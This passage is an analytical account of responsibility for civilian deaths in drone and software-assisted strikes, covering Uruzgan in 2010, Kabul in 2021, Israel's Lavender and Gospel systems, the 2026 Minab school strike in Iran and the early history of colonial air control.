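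He meant "enough" to satisfy the rules of engagement. Holder (2021) explains in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that these rules allowed the team to attack people who showed hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force, but "imminent" did not have to mean immediate. The rules also required positive identification, a reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military target. The crew and the controller mostly used "positive identification" to mean spotting a gun, a misuse that McHale criticised. The gunship's cameras could not show whether the passengers had weapons, so the controller sent for the Predator.

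The crew expected to find weapons and treated their absence as a trick. When the sensor operator noticed cold spots on the passengers' chests in the infrared picture, the pilot replied that such men wrapped their weapons in their clothes to prevent identification. At 5.34 the screeners reported one possible rifle, and the pilot passed this on as "possible". Two minutes later, the Special Forces operations centre in Kandahar logged a positive identification of 43 to 55 people "in two groups carrying weapons". The centre cited the ground commander's report of what the drone had shown, but the drone crew had seen nothing of the kind.

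Reports of children, by contrast, became less certain as they were passed on. At 5.36 the screeners reported "at least one child" near one of the vehicles, and soon afterwards they reported two. The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but not a rifle. He then radioed that there were two "possible children", although the screeners' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to McHale, contained no such qualification.

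Two hours later the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested an age of about twelve, and the pilot reported "early teens". The screeners agreed to "adolescents" and then revised their count to one. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that nothing on the ground had changed during this exchange, only the word for the children. The ground commander later defended the reasoning by saying that some Afghan fighters working with his team were as young as twelve. But whether a child is fighting matters more than the child's age, and nobody had reported this one with a weapon.

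The vehicles' route should have counted in the passengers' favour. Shortly before 7.00, after two F-15 jets had flown overhead, the vehicles turned west, away from the direct route to Khod. The controller said they might be trying to flank his team or to avoid contact. At 7.10 the senior screener, who was following the vehicles on a digital map, typed that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed on her assessment. He told McHale that treating the vehicles as a threat was the "most conservative call", because it kept the soldiers safe.

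An error about the soldiers' own situation also spread. The ground commander had declared an "AirTIC", an informal request for aircraft in case fighting broke out. By the time the request reached the base of two Kiowa helicopters, it had become a "TIC", or troops in contact, meaning soldiers were already exchanging fire. The helicopter crews took off believing that a small team was about to be overrun. Their commander reported trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban fighters, although the Predator crew never saw a heavy weapon. The Kiowas could not receive the drone's video, so their crews had no easy way to discover the mistake.

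### Who could have stopped the helicopters

The ground commander could have refused to order the strike, but he was not the only person in a position to prevent it.

| People | What they had to go on | How they might have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners, Florida | Drone video and a digital map | Warn the drone crew or Kandahar by typed message |
| Predator crew, Nevada | The same video, chat messages and radio | Pass on the screeners' doubts in full |
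| Operations centre, Kandahar | Drone video, maps and a military lawyer | Tell the ground commander to hold fire |
| Ground commander, Khod | Radio reports and intercepted Taliban talk | Refuse or delay the order |
| Helicopter crews | A radio briefing and their own view on arrival | Hold fire if they recognised civilians |

Officers in Kandahar had the best chance to intervene because they had both the video and the authority to do so. For most of the night, however, a captain who had been in the post for three weeks was in charge of monitoring operations. He saw no reason to wake the three more senior officers, who were asleep, and he made no entry in the log for two hours.

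The more experienced captain who relieved him at 7.35 fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked for the straight-line distance between the vehicles and the team, and a sergeant measured it as 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike. He had seen no hostile act or hostile intent on the video, and the report of a child also made him hesitate. He was less clear when McHale's team questioned him, and at one point testified that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".

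At 8.20 Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the Special Forces headquarters at Bagram, telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. He believed the vehicles were approaching Khod. He had not consulted a map and had missed the symbol on the video that showed their direction. The commander at Kandahar, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, understood that Benton wanted a strike but did not order one. Instead, he and his staff agreed to have Apache helicopters force the vehicles to stop so that soldiers could search them.

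The ground commander at Khod knew nothing of this plan. Intelligence he had just received convinced him that Taliban groups were about to surround his team. He said that he sent Kandahar a message between 8.20 and 8.30 to announce the strike, but the transcripts available to McHale's investigators ended at 6.50. The captain on duty at Kandahar insisted that he would have stopped the attack if he had received such a message. The surviving records do not show which account is correct, although the answer matters a great deal for assigning blame.

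At 8.46 the Kiowas destroyed all three vehicles. According to one of McHale's investigators, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the gunship's crew first saw them and 15 kilometres away when the missiles hit. Within six minutes someone reported women at the scene, and within 25 minutes the first children. There were no weapons. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they had travelled together in the dark for safety. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23.

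### Who answered for Uruzgan

McHale blamed ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision to engage and badly defined terms. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He did not find that the strike had broken the law of war or the rules of engagement. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), from U.S. Forces Afghanistan, reports that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and American forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. These were administrative measures, though a reprimand in an officer's permanent file can damage a career.

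McChrystal left it to the Air Force to deal with the Predator crew. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who led the Air Force's investigation, accepted the basic facts but thought McHale had exaggerated the crew's part. Holder gives a reason to take Otto's view seriously. The transcript contains everything the crew said and heard, but only what the ground controller said over their radio channel, and none of the discussions at Kandahar or Bagram. Readers therefore get a vivid impression of a few coarse people in Nevada but learn almost nothing about the officers above them.

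The crew's jargon can also mislead. The safety observer explained that coordinators typed "kill chain" in the chat room to keep irrelevant messages out during a strike. Without that context, the sensor operator's reminder to the coordinator just before the strike, "Remember, Killchain!", sounds like eagerness to kill.

However, the crew's omissions mattered. The crew did not select the target or order the attack, but the ground commander had to rely largely on what they chose to tell him. He could not properly weigh the presence of civilians if the people watching the video had already played down the evidence for it. The crew briefly discussed "proportionality and distinction", two of the legal duties described earlier, but treated them as something for the ground commander to work out. The pilot said he was not very worried about them from the crew's standpoint.

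Holder argues that everyone involved treated the rules as a list of conditions to satisfy (weapons, adult men and hostile movement) and so never asked whether the passengers were insurgents. This fits the conversation between the crew and the controller well, because even when they considered that the vehicles might be leaving, they pictured fighters escaping. It fits events in Kandahar less well, where a legal test led Cowan to object. The rules could support a strike or an objection to one, and much depended on whether the person applying them had already decided who was in the vehicles.

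### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a car in a family compound. The military believed the car held explosives and fighters from the local branch of Islamic State. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine others. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, the dead included three of his children, aged 20, 16 and 10, and five younger children, the youngest aged two.

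General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially called it a "righteous strike". After journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day, he called it a "horrible tragedy", as Coffee or Die reported. The Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, then asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, to review the strike. Said, whose team interviewed 29 people, attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

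Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. It differs from automation bias because the belief need not come from a machine. If it affected the team in Kabul, longer surveillance would not necessarily have corrected the mistake. The team could have taken each ordinary stop Ahmadi made and each object he loaded as another reason to suspect him, and after eight hours would have had a longer list of suspicious acts but no better evidence of who he was.

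The team still had a chance to stop the strike. CBS News reported that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed. Said was certain that the team had missed the child and had not ignored a known risk. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, he said he had spent weeks reviewing material that the team had to digest within hours. This is a fair warning against hindsight, and it helps explain why the team overlooked the child, but it does less to explain why they were following Ahmadi. If someone had spotted the child, the team might still have killed Ahmadi, who was innocent, once his car was away from the house.

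The Pentagon classified Said's report and released only a one-page summary, so it is much harder than in Uruzgan to say who else could have intervened. The strike team could have held fire if anyone had seen the child, and whoever approved the launch could have asked for more evidence about Ahmadi. But outsiders cannot trace a particular doubt from one person to the next from the summary. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

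Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and left discipline to the chain of command. In December 2021 Austin accepted two senior commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. The Pentagon's spokesman blamed a breakdown in process rather than misconduct or poor leadership. The United States had given six officers administrative penalties for the Uruzgan strike without finding a crime, so it could have penalized people involved in the Kabul strike too.

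Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone operations from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique", given the pressure of the evacuation and the fear of another bombing. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that there are problems in the methods of the drone programme as a whole. Two strikes cannot show how common such errors are. But the Uruzgan strike, which happened eleven years earlier and without an evacuation, also involved an early suspicion that hardened, a child whose presence did not stop the attack, and information that failed to reach the right person.

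### Does distance make killing easy?

Critics have often suggested that drone crews kill readily because they are far away and see their victims on a screen. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that people resist killing less as their distance from the victim grows. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 that drone operators might develop a "Playstation" mentality.

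In the Uruzgan case, the sensor operator called one vehicle "a beautiful target", and the pilot hoped that the passengers would drown as they crossed a river. But the people who wanted to strike were not always the most distant. The controller, who was on the ground and thought himself in danger, called the vehicles "bad" before the Predator arrived. The helicopter crews who fired were in the air above the scene. The screeners in Florida, who were as remote as anyone, raised the strongest doubts. Whether people felt responsible for protecting the soldiers at Khod seems to have mattered more than distance.

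Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study which found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. The drone crews' distance from their targets could explain the difference, but so could their training or the kinds of target they attacked.

Research on the crews' mental health is better developed. In *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Between 2003 and 2011, the drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or counselling episodes per 1,000 person-years, and the other pilots had 15.9. After they adjusted for age, deployments, time in service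 and earlier mental health problems, Otto and Webber found that the drone pilots' rate was only 1.1 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study left out sensor operators and screeners. It also counted only people who had sought help, which pilots may avoid for fear of losing permission to fly.

Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues used surveys, which can pick up people who never see a doctor. In one 2014 paper, based on 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members, 10.7% reported high distress and 1.6% reported a high level of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) symptoms. In another paper that year, 4.3% of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria for PTSD. The two papers measured PTSD differently, so the difference between 1.6% and 4.3% does not necessarily mean that one group was more traumatised. Chappelle and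 his colleagues compared the 4.3% with rates of 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment and less than 1% in drone operators' medical records.

About half of those invited to the first survey responded, and those who declined may have been either more or less distressed than those who took part. The crews also attributed much of their stress to staff shortages, rotating shifts and long hours, so a high distress score does not show that killing caused the distress.

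Moral injury is the lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. A crew member can suffer it without having PTSD, so low PTSD rates do not rule it out. *The Wounds of the Drone Warrior* (2018), by the journalist Eyal Press, describes a survey of 141 people in remote combat operations, mostly intelligence staff, about their reactions to killing. Three-quarters reported grief, remorse or sadness, and many said these feelings had lasted a month or more. Such feelings do not in themselves amount to moral injury, and a survey of this size cannot establish how common it is among drone crews.

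The studies suggest that drone crews do not generally experience killing as a game. Crews often have to keep watching after a strike to count the dead, and they may grieve afterwards, which players do not usually do. But this does not show that crews are reluctant to fire, because someone may fire too readily and suffer for it later. The studies also do not test whether distance makes killing easier, because none of them compared how remote and nearby crews decide when they have the same evidence and face the same pressure to protect troops.

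### What hours of watching add

People watching a drone's video can follow a vehicle, count its passengers and wait for a better moment to strike. McHale praised the ground commander in Uruzgan for waiting. While the commander waited, the vehicles moved away from Khod, which was some of the best evidence that they were not attacking. Someone who decides to strike after hours of surveillance can therefore know much more than someone who decides within a minute, but only if they let new evidence change their conclusion.

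The video rarely showed why the passengers did what they did. When they stopped to pray at dawn, as devout Muslims normally do, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Travelling in a group before dawn looked like military behaviour, but these families did it to protect themselves from the Taliban. Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* notes that drone video can lead commanders to decide before they fully understand what they are seeing. Watching for longer can make this worse, because viewers can mistake familiarity with a vehicle's movements for knowledge of the people inside.

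Local knowledge was not a reliable safeguard. The Afghan forces with the Special Forces team knew the area better than anyone in Nevada, but their advice strengthened the Americans' mistake. They said that nobody drove down from there at night with lights on, and concluded that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements.

A human decision adds most when the person deciding can get evidence that could show the suspicion is wrong. Once the crew in Uruzgan had decided that the passengers were hiding their weapons, seeing no rifles could no longer count against the suspicion. Soldiers could have tested it by searching the vehicles. A search would have put them at some risk and taken time, which a commander who expects an attack may feel he does not have. But the vehicles were more than 12 kilometres away, and if the Apaches had stopped them, soldiers would probably have found the women and children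 within minutes.

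## How chains of command approve targets proposed by software

Staffs use decision-support systems to assemble lists of targets, and people then approve, correct or reject what the software proposes. In February 2026, the staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had to prepare a far longer list than the three vehicles the ground commander at Khod had to decide about. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, too many for anyone to have watched each one for hours. The proposals approved for the first day included an elementary school in Minab.

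### What the software does and what the staff must check

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes software that merges more than 150 data inputs into a single picture for commanders. Such systems can draw on satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and databases of known sites. The software links records that seem to concern the same place or person, and image-recognition models may mark objects such as vehicles or launchers. Users see a map and a list of proposed targets, and can submit one for approval in the same program.

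Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* compares software that proposes targets to a food-delivery app that recommends dishes. The comparison is flippant, but it conveys how little a user may see of the basis for a suggestion. A proposed target has a name, a category and a location, and it can look much the same whether the underlying record is a week old or fifteen years old.

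| Question | What software may supply | What the staff must still check |
|---|---|---|
| What is at these coordinates? | A database entry, objects detected in images | When somebody last confirmed the entry, and from what evidence |
| Is it a military objective? | A label such as "naval facility" | How people use the building now, and what destroying it would achieve |
| Who will be there? | Population data, phone signals | Whether the hour or the day of the week changes the answer |
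| Which weapon and time? | A suggested weapon and its blast area | Whether another choice would spare more civilians |

The screen often does not give staff enough information to answer the questions in the last column, so someone has to find a newer image, call another agency or look the place up online.

Proposals can go wrong in at least two ways that call for different checks. A record may be out of date, as happened at Minab, and a newer image can show this. The software may also wrongly infer from someone's behaviour that he is a fighter. A newer image of his house will not help much in that case, so the reviewer has to look at the evidence behind the inference and ask whether an innocent person could have behaved the same way.

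### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed case of inference involves two systems that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender proposes people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that a target-producing machine had generated 100 targets a day, compared with the about 50 a year that the army had previously found in Gaza.

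The journalist Yuval Abraham published the main account of Lavender in April 2024, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. They did this although an earlier check of several hundred names had found that about 10% were wrong.

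At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The number of wrongful deaths would differ from this figure because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and because people near the targets also died. The officers told +972 that the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and that it often struck such men at home.

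The army denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

In both accounts, software brings together intelligence about suspected militants and a person then checks the result. The accounts disagree on whether the software itself identified people as militants and whether the check was meaningful. The army's directive requires an independent examination but doesn't show how long officers spent on one, so +972 could be right about the army's practice even if the army described its rules accurately. The six anonymous officers may have seen only part of the system, but they were describing their own work. Logs of how long each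 reviewer kept a file open would help considerably to settle the question, and the army would be the one holding them.

Checking a proposed target properly can require reading the material behind it. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after October 2023, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted material. An intelligence officer told the agency that the system had attached a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" to several people's files as incriminating. It was a list of school pupils due to sit an exam. The officer noticed because he read Arabic and opened the file, which someone who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male would be unlikely to do. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency,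 had trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. If analysts come to work from summaries that such a model writes, they will be further removed from the original material.

### How much a quick review can catch

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer spends 20 minutes on each target and catches 70% of the errors, while a hurried one spends 20 seconds and catches 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that neither rejects a correct proposal.

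| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one reviewer | 5.6 hours | 333 hours |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 90 | 30 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.1% | 3.2% |

The hurried review lowers the share of wrong targets only from 10% to 9.1%, but it lets the force truthfully say that a person reviewed every target. The careful review prevents 60 more wrong strikes and takes 328 more hours. That is about five and a half hours for each wrong strike prevented, which is little work when a family's lives are at stake. But a small team can't finish the careful review by the next day, because its 333 hours of work would fill about 42 eight-hour shifts.

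A commander who cannot find 42 reviewers can still approve fewer targets. In 100 hours, the staff could review 300 proposals carefully, miss 9 wrong ones, and leave the other 700 for later. If the commander insists on all 1,000 and the staff rush through the remaining 700, they will miss another 63. By setting the number of targets and the deadline, the commander largely determines how many errors the reviewers will miss.

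The time allowed for review matters legally because the duty of precaution requires only what is feasible. It may be unfair to expect more of a reviewer who has only 20 seconds, but someone higher in the chain of command set that limit.

The percentages are invented. Extra time helps only if the reviewer spends it on evidence the software has not already used. A reviewer who studied the same out-of-date record for 20 minutes would learn no more than in 20 seconds, just as the Tornado's attackers learned little from repeating the computer's own IFF test. A minute or two with the right image might be enough.

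### How the school became a target

Most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind the Minab strike comes from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They described an accumulation of small decisions and several missed chances to prevent the strike. These officials had seen unpublished evidence, but they may also have had reasons to stress some people's failures over others', and nobody can yet compare their account with the investigation's report.

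The mistake began with an outdated record. American intelligence classified the site as a military compound when it was part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the classification stayed in place after the site became a school. According to Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images, the new walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils, according to a Reuters investigation reported in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

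Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Centcom officers created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency was responsible for keeping its data current, but the officers could also have asked how old it was.

As early as 2019, an analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The officials did not tell Bloomberg exactly what the note said. A note about a new wall would have been a reason to look again, and a note that the building was now a school would have been a reason to take it off any target list. In either case, a targeteer who searched the main database in 2026, as procedure would suggest, would not have found the note.

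CNN's sources gave a harsher account. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting from July 2026, quotes officials as saying that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for "expediency", and that this had led directly to the strike on the school. It is unclear whether anyone warned them about Minab in particular. The difference between the accounts matters a great deal for blame. If a warning went unread in the wrong system, the failure was mainly organisational, but if commanders knew that parts of their target data were unreliable and went ahead because checking would take too long, they chose to run the risk.

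The time pressure came from the Trump administration, which wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The officials said that this shortened the time for finalising targets. The Intercept (2026) reports that Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign. There was a military reason to strike so many sites at once, since surprise is hard to repeat, but it is harder to see why the strike on this building could not have waited for a newer image. The building was a fixed site on the edge of a naval base, and the staff could have checked it at any time in the preceding nine years.

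Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of recommended targets, which included assessing how each target served the operation's aims. Investigators found that Maven had reduced much of this work to several minutes.

Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, as well as speed things up. The officials could not explain this expectation. The software gave no advice about the age of the record, and people may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This is a form of automation bias that the aircraft-recognition experiments, which tested the effect of wrong advice, did not cover. Someone who believes the software has checked the date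 has no reason to check it again, so the belief can remove a safeguard even if the software works as intended.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds at around 10.45 local time on Saturday 28 February, about an hour into the war. Saturday is the first day of the Iranian school week, and hundreds of pupils were probably inside. The Public's Radio reports that satellite images suggest precision weapons also struck other buildings in the complex, including a clinic. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

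The published accounts give no indication that the missiles malfunctioned. They seem to have flown to the coordinates the staff had chosen, as semi-autonomous weapons are meant to. The crews who launched them could not see the playground, and checking what was at the coordinates was not normally their job.

### The staff who did not review the site

The Pentagon once had teams to prevent and investigate civilian harm, which the Biden administration built up after the 2021 Kabul strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the Pentagon formalised the programme in 2022 and that it came to include about 200 people, some 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist and one of its senior advisers, told ProPublica he had believed the military was at last becoming serious about civilian harm.

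Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the programme. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut its teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff, and that Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. The Pentagon brought a handful of staff back for the Iran operations. Bryant, whom the Pentagon forced out in 2025, says the programme now exists mostly on paper. He has a personal stake in the matter, but the reported staffing cuts support his account.

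Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this partly to a staff shortage and partly to a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. The second reason is more revealing, because a single remaining specialist could still have looked at the targets closest to towns. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, but the rules did not require them, which makes it difficult to discipline anyone for skipping this one.

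Bloomberg's sources thought it unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have saved the school. Civilian-harm staff map a target's surroundings, estimate how many civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their map should have shown the school, which had a website and a painted playground. But ten people could not have mapped more than 1,000 sites in a few days. Even at 20 minutes a site, they would have needed over four days of eight-hour shifts, and a proper civilian map takes much longer. Someone would probably have had to ask a full team to start months earlier, beginning with the sites nearest to homes and schools.

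Two days after the strike, Hegseth publicly promised a campaign with "no stupid rules of engagement", The Intercept reports. The remark came too late to have caused the strike, but it suggests that a staff officer who asked for another day to check the list might have been unwelcome.

In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told the Senate that the military was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties apart from Minab and had no "indications" of any others. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) contrasts this with the 1,701 civilian deaths, including 254 children, that Iranian opposition media had documented. If those numbers are even roughly right, a team of ten would have had many deaths to investigate.

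### Whether the software was at fault

Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven and for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often come to rely on them in ways the contracts do not describe.

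After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work. These have already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that the check some Centcom staff had imagined was technically possible and that nobody had asked for it or paid for it in time, though they do not show that the earlier version was defective. The new functions may also make the original problem worse, because staff who wrongly believed that Maven would flag stale records now have some reason to believe it and may check unflagged records even less carefully.

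Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, but this conflicts with Bloomberg's account less than the headline suggests. People entered the classification, failed to correct it, set the deadline and approved the target, and no one has reported that an algorithm mistook a playground for a naval yard. Bloomberg's officials did not dispute any of that when they spoke of over-reliance on AI, which is something people do. "AI error" would be misleading because it moves attention to the tool from the officers who trusted it and whoever trained them.

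The published accounts do not show whether Maven ranked the school highly because of its wrong classification. If the software moved the site up the list because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority, it amplified an old error. If planners would have hit every building on that base anyway, Maven made little difference except to their speed.

### The UN finding and the American reply

The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found, in a report to the Human Rights Council, that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

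The finding covers a second strike the same day, in the town of Lamerd. A weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people. Reason reports that a girls' volleyball team was practising at the complex, and that the gym, like the school, was down the road from a military base.

The mission's report is not binding, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is much lower than a criminal court's. Its finding is about a state, not any particular officer. Still, "beyond negligence" is the most important phrase in the report, because it implies something worse than an honest mistake. It fits CNN's account of commanders who ignored warnings better than Bloomberg's account of many small failures, though both rely on anonymous claims and neither proves the mission right.

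The American government has said little about the strike, and its account has changed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hegseth told reporters on 4 March that the Pentagon was investigating and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets". President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame. But officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A preliminary military assessment had reached the same conclusion by the time the formal investigation opened in March. On 14 July Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report, and a senior administration official, asked about the strike, repeated that the United States does not target civilians.

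That reply does not address the mission's main criticism, which was that the United States failed to verify the target. A force can fail to do that without intending to hit civilians. Human Rights Watch likewise argued in March that the duty to take all feasible precautions applied even if nobody had deliberately attacked a school.

### The report that the Pentagon has not released

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Centcom, who was to interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. Centcom received the general's findings in April. An official told CNN the delay since then was due to the need to trace mistakes going back years. Bloomberg's sources say the report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing.

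DIA analysts almost always review all the available intelligence after a notable strike to judge what happened and what effect it had, but by early July military leaders had not ordered such a review of this strike. One of CNN's sources said that it could not take place alongside the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme and the agency's director lost his job.

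Centcom also let only a few officers see the interviews. Such secrecy can protect witnesses and keep their accounts independent, but American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time, perhaps from the same database. Those who had not seen the interviews could not learn which of the database's records to distrust.

In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report on the Iran school strike, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon personnel they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had not announced a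 final decision on the date.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections and have promised to investigate how Hegseth has run the Pentagon, which their aides say could include the Iran war, according to Cyprus Mail's *Hegseth’s future in doubt despite Trump’s backing* (2026). In late November, Centcom had still not published its report and Hegseth had not explained the strike, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

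The annual defence bill might force the Pentagon to hand over its final report on the investigation. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft is also meant to compel its release. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that negotiators were still working on the bill in early December. The House wording is weak because the 30 days start only when the Pentagon calls the investigation complete, and because the report would go to a committee, which could receive it in secret.

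No published account of the investigation so far mentions anyone being disciplined for the strike. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers complained to Hegseth on 8 October of an "apparent lack of action and accountability", so they seem to have known of no punishments either. Someone may still have been punished, since the military can reprimand an officer privately. If the investigation really is unfinished, commanders may be waiting for it to finish before they discipline anyone.

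Until the report appears, people outside the investigation cannot tell who last confirmed the site's classification, or whether the person who approved the strike saw any image of the site taken after 2017. They also do not know whether a lawyer reviewed this target individually or as one line in a long list, or which commanders, if any, heard that the target data were out of date, and whether they heard it before 28 February. The responsibility of the officer who approved the strike on the school depends heavily on whether he had been told that the record was sound or warned that it was not.

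## How colonial air control worked and who answered for it

Air control meant policing colonial territory mainly by bombing or the threat of it. Britain also used it in mandates, former enemy territories that it governed under the League of Nations, including Iraq in the 1920s. British MPs asked who had approved the bombing of villages and how many people it had killed, a century before American lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on Minab. Most of their questions concerned Iraq. The aircraft had crews and the bombs had no guidance, so people made every choice in an operation, but MPs rarely got a clear answer.

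### From Libya to Iraq

Italian airmen dropped the first bombs from aeroplanes in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya. The pilot Giulio Gavotti threw small bombs by hand at camps near Tripoli. The bombs did little damage, but over the next decade the colonial powers learned to use aircraft against people who had none.

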